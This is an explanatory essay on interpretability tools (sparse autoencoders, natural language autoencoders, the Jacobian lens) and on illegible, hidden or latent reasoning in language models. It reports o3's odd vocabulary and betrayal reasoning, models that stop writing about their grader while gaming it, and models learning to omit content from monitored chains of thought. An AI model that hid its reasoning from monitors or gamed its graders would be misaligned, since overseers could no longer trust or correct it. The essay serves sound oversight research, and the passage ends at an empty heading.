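Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4.1, 2.9), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding three times (1, 1) to (1, 0) gives (4, 3), which is close to the original but leaves (0.1, −0.1) unexplained. The patterns are candidates for features, which are patterns that track something and that researchers can locate and alter. To find out what a pattern tracks, a person or another model looks at the texts in which it is most active.

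*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The autoencoder also missed some concepts, and had units for only just over half of London's boroughs.

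A unit's label can be misleading even when the unit responds reliably. One unit was active when the model flattered the user, but Chalmers points out that a model could flatter people without having a concept of flattery. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which an autoencoder's units matched recognisable patterns in the input but had little effect on what the network did.

Researchers measure what such a tool misses by rebuilding the activations from its output and scoring the copies. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and a score of 0 means the copies are no better than using the average activation every time. The 2024 study reported that its autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new version of the method that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

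### Natural Language Autoencoders

A list of features still needs an interpreter. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, the newer tool in its title replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. Each round of training has three steps:

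1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation from it.
3. The training program compares this activation with the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that produce good copies.

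The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore prompted another model to summarise passages of text by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries before the main training. This produced reconstruction scores of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

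In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote anything, the verbaliser's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured something the model was using to plan its rhyme.

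Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two copies were encoding information in the exact wording of the descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of what the reconstructor recovers seems to depend on what the descriptions mean in English. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds evidence from word analogies (man is to king as woman is to queen) that the translation has some compositional structure. The interpreter looked for similar structure in the herder's language when she recombined his words.

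The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Because the verbaliser is a whole language model, it may also add plausible guesses that go beyond what the activation contains.

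A high reconstruction score does not guarantee a readable translation. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers' text became garbled as their scores rose. The reconstructor could use strings that no person could read, much like those the engineer found passing between two AI systems. The summaries have prevented this so far, but the writing in the descriptions still gets worse as training continues, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would produce a private code.

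Descriptions can also score higher by quoting the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives the activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, and it scored about 0.8. But a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. According to the paper, this is not a serious problem at present, because the descriptions did about as well as the standard ones on most tests of usefulness. Still, a description could get most of the score by copying the words the model has just read, without showing how the model represents them.

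### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), needs less computation and looks for activations that are ready to affect what the model says. In calculus, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how small changes to its activations would affect the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. They average the results over a thousand prompts, because in any single passage an activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to that passage. Apart from some rescaling, the lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score of

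*W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the activation, *J* is the averaged table, and *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that such an activation generally disposes the model to produce, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 first at successively later layers, in the order that a person would calculate them.

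Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it had a large influence on what the model could report. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into its J-space part, which held 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Replacing the J-space part with that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

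Other abilities do not seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also does not show how concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs or that they do not. Gurnee and colleagues cannot interpret some of the lists, especially those from the first third of the layers.

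### What the translations leave out

The three tools recover different amounts of the activations and fail in different ways.

| Tool | Output | Variation accounted for | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features, which need labels | At least 65% in the 2024 study | Gaps in the dictionary; many units that are hard to interpret |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | 60–80% | False details; copied text |
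| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | Never more than 10% | No record of how concepts combine; some unreadable lists |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the three tools, because they come from different models and layers, and the lens is not meant to rebuild activations. But all three tools leave something out, which could be noise, detail or content that people have no words for.

What a description leaves out of an internal state could be noise, meaning variation that makes no difference to the rest of the calculation, or detail, meaning information that people could express if they had enough room. A police artist cannot redraw a face exactly from one page of description, even though English can describe any feature of a nose or a chin. A Natural Language Autoencoder has a similar problem, because it must fit thousands of precise numbers into fewer than 500 tokens.

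Much of what the Jacobian lens misses appears to be ordinary. Most sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping. In one test, a model continued a passage with line breaks at the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. People have words for line length, so it was missing from the lens only because the model was not using it in a form it could put into words.

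People may also be able to describe something that the model cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which someone has trained to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase, yet the model may be unable to name it even though other tools can detect it.

The percentages do not measure how much content a tool has translated. The J-space part of a concept accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation but had most of the effect when the model had to name the concept. An untranslated 1 per cent could therefore matter more than an untranslated 30 per cent.

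Researchers could test this by replacing a model's activations with versions rebuilt from the descriptions. If the model performed just as well, whatever the descriptions missed was probably noise for that task. If it performed worse, they could allow longer descriptions. If the drop in performance then shrank steadily, that would suggest the earlier descriptions had lacked detail. If it stopped shrinking, English might be unable to capture some of the content, or the verbaliser might just be bad at describing it.

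### Locating a feature and interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers should separate locating a feature from interpreting it. Locating a feature means specifying where it is in the network, when it is active, and what happens when someone alters it. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it represents. The doctors with the red light had partly located gloobishness, since they could tell when it was present, but they could not interpret it.

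The paper describes a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation and to a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony seems about to come to rest but goes somewhere else. It also responds when an exception changes how people should read a law, when a program takes a different path near the end and so gives a different result, and when the most striking object in a picture turns out to be part of the background. People might label the feature "broken expectations", but the model might be grouping these cases by something more specific, and the label would then be wrong for other cases.

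To search for such features, Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for a combination of three signs:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly, across a defined range of inputs.
- Altering it has a reliable effect on the model's calculations or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give weak or conflicting accounts of it, although the structure itself remains stable.

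The paper recommends comparing the feature's effects with those of random changes of the same size, and testing them on data not used in the search. These precautions would help to show that the model uses the feature, but not that people cannot understand it, because conflicting interpretations may be the interpreters' fault. For example, the paper describes a feature that makes the first and fifteenth words more likely to contain the letter "a". This might baffle everybody until someone noticed the pattern, which can be explained in one sentence.

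Existing methods may also be poor at finding such features. One common method is to train a probe, a simple program that learns to detect some property from a network's activations. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece became white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board, but the researchers had to label the squares and pieces before they could train the probes. Training a probe for gloobishness would likewise require examples that someone had already labeled.

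Pierucci and colleagues complain about this bias towards familiar concepts. They compare the lack of unfamiliar ones to a puzzle attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why nobody had seen aliens if the universe was so large.

The complaint applies less directly to the three translation methods, because none of them starts with a list of concepts. But each one relies on human words. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but people usually judge those features by whether they can label them. A Natural Language Autoencoder learns to describe activations by training on English summaries, and the Jacobian lens can output only tokens already in the model's vocabulary. If a model did represent gloobishness, the Natural Language Autoencoder's verbaliser might describe it as "damp", and nobody would notice that the description had left something out.

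No one has yet confirmed a feature that people cannot interpret. Pierucci and colleagues say that their own examples are hypothetical. The unreadable lists from the Jacobian lens are candidates, but Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lists are noise, concepts without single-token names, or real content that the researchers fail to recognise. The units that nobody could label in the 2024 study are also candidates. Before calling any candidate uninterpretable, researchers would need to show that the model uses it and then seriously try to learn it, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

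### Reading a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a nearly opposite programme that doesn't postpone questions about meaning. He wants to describe what happens inside AI systems using propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. For example, believing that it is raining and wanting it to rain are different attitudes to the same proposition.

Translating a network's internal state into words requires knowing how its active concepts combine into a proposition and what role that proposition plays. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If a bank's program represents the members of some group as often being refused loans, that representation might record a fact or serve as a goal.

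The long-term aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it gives a certain move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that it therefore intends to make that move. Chalmers compares the project to radical interpretation as David Lewis described it in 1974, where the interpreter knows every physical fact about the speaker. In Davidson's version, she knows only the speaker's behaviour. Lewis's version is a thought experiment when applied to people, but researchers can record nearly all the relevant numbers in an AI system.

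Anyone translating a network's internal states into words needs a theory of what those states represent. Chalmers describes two principles that many philosophers combine. According to one, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that responds to cats represents cats. According to the other, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, so the unit represents cats if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Probes rely mainly on information and the Jacobian lens mainly on use, so their results are worth checking against each other.

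The numbers inside a network may not fully determine what its states represent, because on many theories that depends partly on the system's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid people call "water" looks and tastes like ours but isn't H₂O. Their word refers to that other substance, even if nothing inside their heads distinguishes them from us. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

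Researchers have made some progress in reading whole propositions from a network's activations. Chalmers reports that Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find people's names in a language model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe detected which name belonged with which country, using the fact that when the model connects two concepts, it gives them matching values in a particular part of its activations. With these probes, the researchers could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The model's activations therefore had something like the structure of a simple sentence, at least in this small artificial setting.

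The programme can accommodate models that do not think in sentences. Chalmers counts map-like representations as attitudes too, and he allows contents that are sets of possible worlds. The programme could therefore handle Rayo's coordinate language, since each of its strings corresponds to such a set. Chalmers also accepts that a system may represent propositions that no human language can express, and he suggests inventing new notation to record them as well as possible. A thought log could contain an entry that no one can explain, such as "The river is gloobish".

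The programme assumes that there are contents that can be true or false, and states that play roles similar to those of beliefs and goals. Eklund's languages without truth conditions would not fit easily into a log of this kind. Cappelen and Dever doubted that AI systems had anything like desires, but Chalmers replies that the roles can be very easy to fill. In his broad sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70. This makes the programme easier to apply, but learning that a system has goals becomes less informative, because simple appliances such as some dishwashers might have them too.

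A model's chain of thought needs no translation because it is already written in sentences, but Chalmers warns that, as a thought log, it often misreports what the model is doing and leaves out important things. For example, Claude explained a sum by saying it had carried the 1. The explanation was easy to read, but researchers had to trace the calculation itself to discover that it was wrong.

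## Reasoning that people cannot read

Claude's account of its sum was easy to read but wrong. Other models write chains of thought that nobody can follow and then give a correct answer in ordinary English. Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 6 writes "60 marinade 42 marinade 102" and then answers 102. The numbers make sense, since 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and their sum is 102, but the purpose of "marinade" is much harder to work out.

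The word "marinade" could be shorthand, meaning "plus" the first time and "makes" the second. It could be filler, like "um" in speech. It could carry something that the model needs and English cannot easily express. Or the model might have computed the answer in its activations before it wrote anything, in which case the line played no part in producing the answer. A word would be a candidate for alien content only if it carried something people could not express, and nobody can tell whether it does just by looking at it.

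### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can edit a chain of thought and make the model continue from the edited version. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses several such edits to find out when a model can succeed without its chain. One edit replaces the chain with the text of the question, repeated until it is as long as the original chain. Another shuffles all the tokens, and another keeps only a fraction of them. The paper also records whether the correct answer still appears in the edited chain, because the model could copy it. For example, shuffling "60 marinade 42 marinade 102" would leave the answer, 102, somewhere in the chain.

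Repeating the question is a useful control because even meaningless text can help a model. The network runs once more for each extra token, and later runs can use the activations from earlier ones. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small networks to write rows of dots before answering. The networks then solved problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

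A further edit would replace the odd words with a plain English paraphrase. The table shows how each edit should affect the model's accuracy.

| What the odd words are | Delete them | Replace them with padding | Paraphrase them | Remove the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | worse | worse | no change | worse |
| Filler | no change | no change | nothing to paraphrase | worse |
| Room to calculate | worse | no change | nothing to paraphrase | worse |
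| Useful content in an unfamiliar form | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Unused, because the work is in the activations | no change | no change | no change | no change |

If a model performs worse after every edit to its reasoning, that does not necessarily mean the reasoning contains something humans cannot interpret. The paraphrase may have been wrong, as when an interpreter writes "white" for a word that means "liquid". The edited text may also be so unlike anything the model would write that it performs worse for that reason. Researchers could check for this by making equally poor edits to passages they can read.

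### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known odd vocabulary comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, read the model's full chains of thought. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that o3 often used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "marinade" where their dictionary meanings made little sense. They were studying whether training could stop a model from secretly breaking rules, and the strange words made it harder to tell what o3 was planning.

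Bronson Schoen of Apollo has since described these words in a podcast interview. He estimates that they are close to their English meanings about a third of the time, according to *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand") (Techno 之王, 2026). In the other cases, their meaning is too vague to determine. The words also become much more common as training goes on.

"Craft" is one of the easier words to interpret. The model seems to use it for moving from its private working to the reply that the user will see, as in "let's craft message to final". An interpreter could write a rule for this, much as she did for the herder's "na". The model also writes "Myself", with a capital letter, for the particular copy of itself that is running. Its reasoning about Myself may be alarming, but the content is familiar. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player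 can cooperate with or betray the other, it reasoned that Myself could betray the other player because the copies would disappear once they had the reward.

The word "illusions" is harder to interpret. Sometimes it seems to refer to creating a false impression. At other times, the model writes "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths problem, with no connection to the text around it, and then continues with the problem. The word may therefore be shorthand in some places and filler in others. If researchers deleted every "illusions" and accuracy fell slightly, they would not know which uses had mattered, so they would have to test the uses separately.

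Schoen argues that nothing in training pushes the chain of thought towards standard English. The model has plenty of space to reason and develops abbreviations, like a person typing notes on a phone. This explanation would account for both shorthand and filler, but it gives no particular reason to expect the chain of thought to express content that people lack.

Quine's linguist would settle what a word means by asking the speaker. But if a user asks o3 why it keeps saying "illusions", it replies that it has never used the word. It treats its reasoning and its conversation as separate channels, so the denial may be sincere, if a model can be sincere. Editing the chain of thought would be a better test, but only OpenAI and researchers it gives access to can do that for o3. The uses that Schoen could not interpret may have a meaning that this test would reveal, or they may have no meaning.

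Most users would not see these words anyway, because companies often show a summary of the chain instead. Techno 之王 describes research that extracted the original chains of several models and compared them with their summaries. A model's complaint that a task was annoying appeared in the summary as excitement about the challenge. A reader would have understood the summary easily but been misled by it.

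Length can also make plain English unreadable in practice. The chain of thought came to about 100 million tokens in a single evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Reading it would take about 5,000 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Techno 之王 reports that AISI had a model mark the important passages, and that even these were far too many to read.

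### Garbled chains in other models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, measured how easy the chains of 14 reasoning models were to follow and found that o3 was not unusual. All the models except Anthropic's Claude models produced some illegible chains, though they returned to clear English for their answers. Their chains became harder to follow as the questions became more difficult. Jose linked the illegibility to reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct final answers.

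Jose then removed the illegible parts of the reasoning chains and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the illegible parts could not all have been filler, and the model could not have finished all the work in its activations. The model may have been writing steps it needed in shorthand, or the passages may only have given the network room to calculate. Distinguishing these possibilities would require filling the gaps with padding and testing paraphrases.

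When Jose had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, their less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. This also counts against the idea that the garbled text held special insights. If strange language let a model think something useful that it could not think in English, one would expect attempts with more of it to do better. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. Otherwise, the garbled chains could look unhelpful only because models wrote them when the questions were hard.

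One explanation Jose considers is vestigial tokens, words left over from training. Suppose a model happens to write "marinade" on the way to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning makes the whole chain of reasoning more likely, including "marinade", even if the word contributed nothing. If this happens often enough, the model could start using the word habitually. The software that runs a model can also garble its text, for example by choosing too many improbable tokens. Before treating a strange passage as a sign of how a model thinks, researchers should check that the same thing happens on another system with the recommended settings.

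### Traces that describe the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave networks reasoning text that was useless as reasoning. The task was to find a path through a maze. A*, a standard search method, solves such mazes by keeping a list of squares to explore and repeatedly choosing the one that looks most promising. The trace of a search records which squares A* added to its list and which it finished with. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

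The researchers trained some networks on mazes with only their solutions, and others on mazes with correct traces followed by solutions. The networks trained on correct traces did much better, but they sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Networks trained on traces from different mazes did about as well as those trained on the right traces, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

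Anyone who knows A* can read a swapped trace. It lists the squares a search explored, but the list is wrong for the maze the network was given. This is almost the reverse of o3's case, where the words were unreadable but might have served some function.

The networks are unlikely to have turned the traces into a private code in which "explore square 12" meant something true about the present maze. The swapped traces in the training data had no connection with the mazes they accompanied, so learning to imitate them would not have taught a network to put information about a maze into its trace. The traces more likely gave the network room to calculate, as the dots did. A direct test would be to give a trained network a trace it had written for a different maze. If it still found the right path, it did not need the trace for information about the present maze.

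The objection would be stronger if the network had been trained by reinforcement learning. A network rewarded only for correct paths may write whatever helps it find them, whether or not the text means what it seems to mean. *Ceiling of a Task* applies its edits to models from different stages of reinforcement learning on maths problems, as well as to finished reasoning models with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Comparing the stages can show whether a model depends more or less on its actual words as training proceeds.

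### Feeding activations back in place of words

A model that writes a chain of thought has to put each step into tokens, and a token keeps very little of the information in the list of numbers that the last layer computes. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens can convey at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, though a network would use far fewer.

In latent reasoning, a model works through steps without writing them as words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed the list of numbers from the model's last layer straight back in as the next input. The model could take several such steps before it returned to writing tokens. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes designs that go further, in which the model reasons entirely inside its internal state instead of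 thinking out loud in text.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out what these lists of numbers could do. The task was to decide which of two places can be reached by following one-way connections. Suppose one-way roads lead from Ash to Birch and Cedar, from Birch to Dale, from Cedar to Elm, from Elm to Fern, and from Gorse to Heath. Which can a traveller reach from Ash, Fern or Heath?

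A model that reasons in words has to choose one road. It might write "Ash, Birch, Dale", find that Dale is a dead end, and have to start again from Ash. The latent model can follow both roads at once. In the mathematical construction, each town has its own list of numbers, and the model's state is a weighted sum of the lists for the towns reached so far. At each step, the network finds every road from these towns, adds the towns at the other end, and makes the weights equal. With *n* towns, each weight is 1/√*n*, which keeps the state's length as a vector the same.

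| Step | Towns in the state | Amount of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ash | 1.00 |
| 1 | Ash, Birch, Cedar | 0.58 |
| 2 | Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dale, Elm | 0.45 |
| 3 | Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dale, Elm, Fern | 0.41 |

After three steps, the network compares the state with its lists for Fern and Heath. If the lists for different towns do not overlap, the result is 0.41 for Fern and 0 for Heath, so the answer is Fern.

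Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can solve any problem of this kind in *D* steps, where *D* is the largest number of roads on any shortest route between two towns. For networks that write tokens and have a fixed number of layers, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of towns, though somebody might still find a faster method. Networks that the researchers trained on the task began to hold several paths in one state without being taught to.

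### Whether such a state works like a sentence

The state after step 2 contains Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dale and Elm, but no part of it means "reachable" or "and". All its parts do the same job, as in a flat language. It also has no word order, because adding Birch to Cedar gives the same result as adding Cedar to Birch. A sum of the lists for Birch and Dale therefore could not show which way the road between them runs. Another part of the network has to store the roads. To put "a road runs from Birch to Dale" into a single state, the network would need some way to mark where the road starts and where it ends, such as the matching values that let researchers recover "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations.

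Although the state is not much like a sentence, its content is easy to put into one: a traveller from Ash can reach any of these five towns by at most two roads. Eklund's row of predicates, "mortal senile wise", similarly had a familiar meaning once there was a convention for reading it. The convention here comes from how the network uses the state. If the network had instead been guessing where a lost traveller was, the same sum might have meant "in one of these five towns". The numbers alone don't distinguish the two readings, but the network's next step does, because it follows every road from every town.

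Eklund suggested that a language's strangeness might depend on how its users think. If so, the latent model would count as strange, because it reaches its answer without ever forming a sentence about Ash. But only the form of its reasoning would be unfamiliar. An English speaker could state the truth conditions of that reasoning, as with Rayo's coordinate sentences.

In this small case, people can also read the state directly by comparing it with each town's list of numbers to see which towns it contains. This works because the state is made up of lists that the network already uses for the towns. A larger model might use states that are not sums of anything in its vocabulary, and people would then need tools like those that translate other activations. Hao and colleagues trained their model by gradually replacing the written steps of solutions with latent ones, so its states began as substitutes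 for steps that people could read. Training without written steps would do less to keep a model's states close to steps that people can read.

### Recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Sify, an Indian technology site, explains the technique through the work of the researcher Sebastian Raschka. The model passes its activations through the same layers several times, instead of having more layers added. For example, a network with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 three times takes 100 steps instead of 60, without any extra weights.

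Looping lets a model do more calculation before it writes each token. A looped model can still keep an ordinary chain of thought, whereas a model like Hao and colleagues' replaces parts of the chain with activations. The concern was that Astra would need to write down less of its reasoning, and that later models might hardly need to write any down. Researchers call such unwritten reasoning "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

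Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the story without denying that Astra used recurrence. He said that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. Depth is the number of calculations a model must do in sequence before it writes a token. Hashim points out that GPT-4 could not do much in a single step, which is why later models began to write out their reasoning. If Astra's steps are at most twice as deep, it should still have to write down a good deal of its reasoning.

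Pachocki's figure changed some people's minds. The essay *astra is hard to monitor* collects reactions to it. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, had called the report very bad if true, but now described the change as a minor increase in hidden steps. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that looping was much like adding more layers, and would have worried more if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 passes through the network before each token. Greenblatt had always worried most about the next models, which could loop far more.

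However, two networks of the same depth can differ enormously in skill, just as two chess players who each have a minute to think will not calculate equally far ahead. Pachocki's figure therefore puts a limit on one source of unwritten reasoning, but it does not measure how much of that reasoning Astra does.

OpenAI's own tests did show a decline. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the story, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention incriminating facts about what the model is doing. A few days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons for such declines, without mentioning recurrent depth. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about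 their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

Tomek Korbak, who studied the problem at OpenAI, also blamed a jump in intelligence rather than the architecture. But *astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have contributed. According to the essay, OpenAI accepts that looping had some effect but considers it small. Raschka warned that nobody had publicly confirmed a link between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning.

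Evidence from smaller looped models is confounded by other changes, which *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to separate from the effect of looping. It compares two looped models from the Ouro family across eight tasks, running their layers four times and then eight. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four. Changes in the length of their chains of thought also did not correlate significantly with changes in how much a monitor could learn from them. The length of a looped model's chain of thought is therefore a poor measure of how much of its reasoning is missing from the text.

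In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reported that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without a chain of thought. This means that architecture can matter, which OpenAI had played down in its September statements, but it does not show that looping caused the decline in Astra.

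### How far models get without writing

The same study identified a more general cause. Models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity after their initial training on very large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

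Better prediction would plausibly lead to more unwritten reasoning, because people often leave out steps when they write. If a text says that 17 boxes of 6 eggs contain 102 eggs, a model can predict "102" reliably only by doing the multiplication before it reaches that number. As a model gets better at predicting such texts, it will tend to get better at doing the missing steps in its activations. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for this correlation and adds that designs such as looping can increase the effect.

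AISI has measured how far this has gone by giving models maths problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

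*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks, including puzzles, looking up chains of facts and reasoning about causes. It estimated that Astra can do tasks of about 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought. The improvement was especially clear on tasks where each step depends on the one before. The same group had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

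AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Unwritten steps can still use ideas that people understand. A person who does a sum in her head uses the same ideas as one who does it on paper, and the hidden steps that the Jacobian lens found in Claude's arithmetic were also familiar. Astra's problems are much harder, and it might solve some of them with methods or concepts that people do not have. Its scores cannot settle whether it does, because they measure only whether its answers are right.

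Models can also stop writing down familiar content during training. Apollo found that models early in reinforcement learning wrote at length about what their grader would reward. According to Techno 之王, they stopped writing about this later in training, but their behaviour matched what the grader rewarded even more closely. Whatever replaced the written remarks probably had similar content, since it affected the models' behaviour in much the same way.

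### Readable text with pieces missing

A model's chain of thought can be in clear English and still omit the part that a reader most needs. Researchers test how easily models can do this by giving them a rule about their reasoning, such as never mentioning a particular subject, and checking whether they follow it. They call the ability to follow such rules controllability.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling their chains of thought. Six months later, the Astra system card gave very different results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

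| Model | Share of chains that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its chain of thought. AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at omitting what they were told to omit, but still had difficulty doing so for tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, these tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some tests in OpenAI's study, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past a monitor.

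Controllability, meaning a model's ability to control what its reasoning mentions, is a separate issue from strange vocabulary. A model that follows an instruction not to mention goats in its reasoning knows what it is avoiding, at least in the sense that it can follow the rule. The person who gave the instruction also knows, but someone reading only the reasoning cannot see that anything was left out.

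### Looking for a private code

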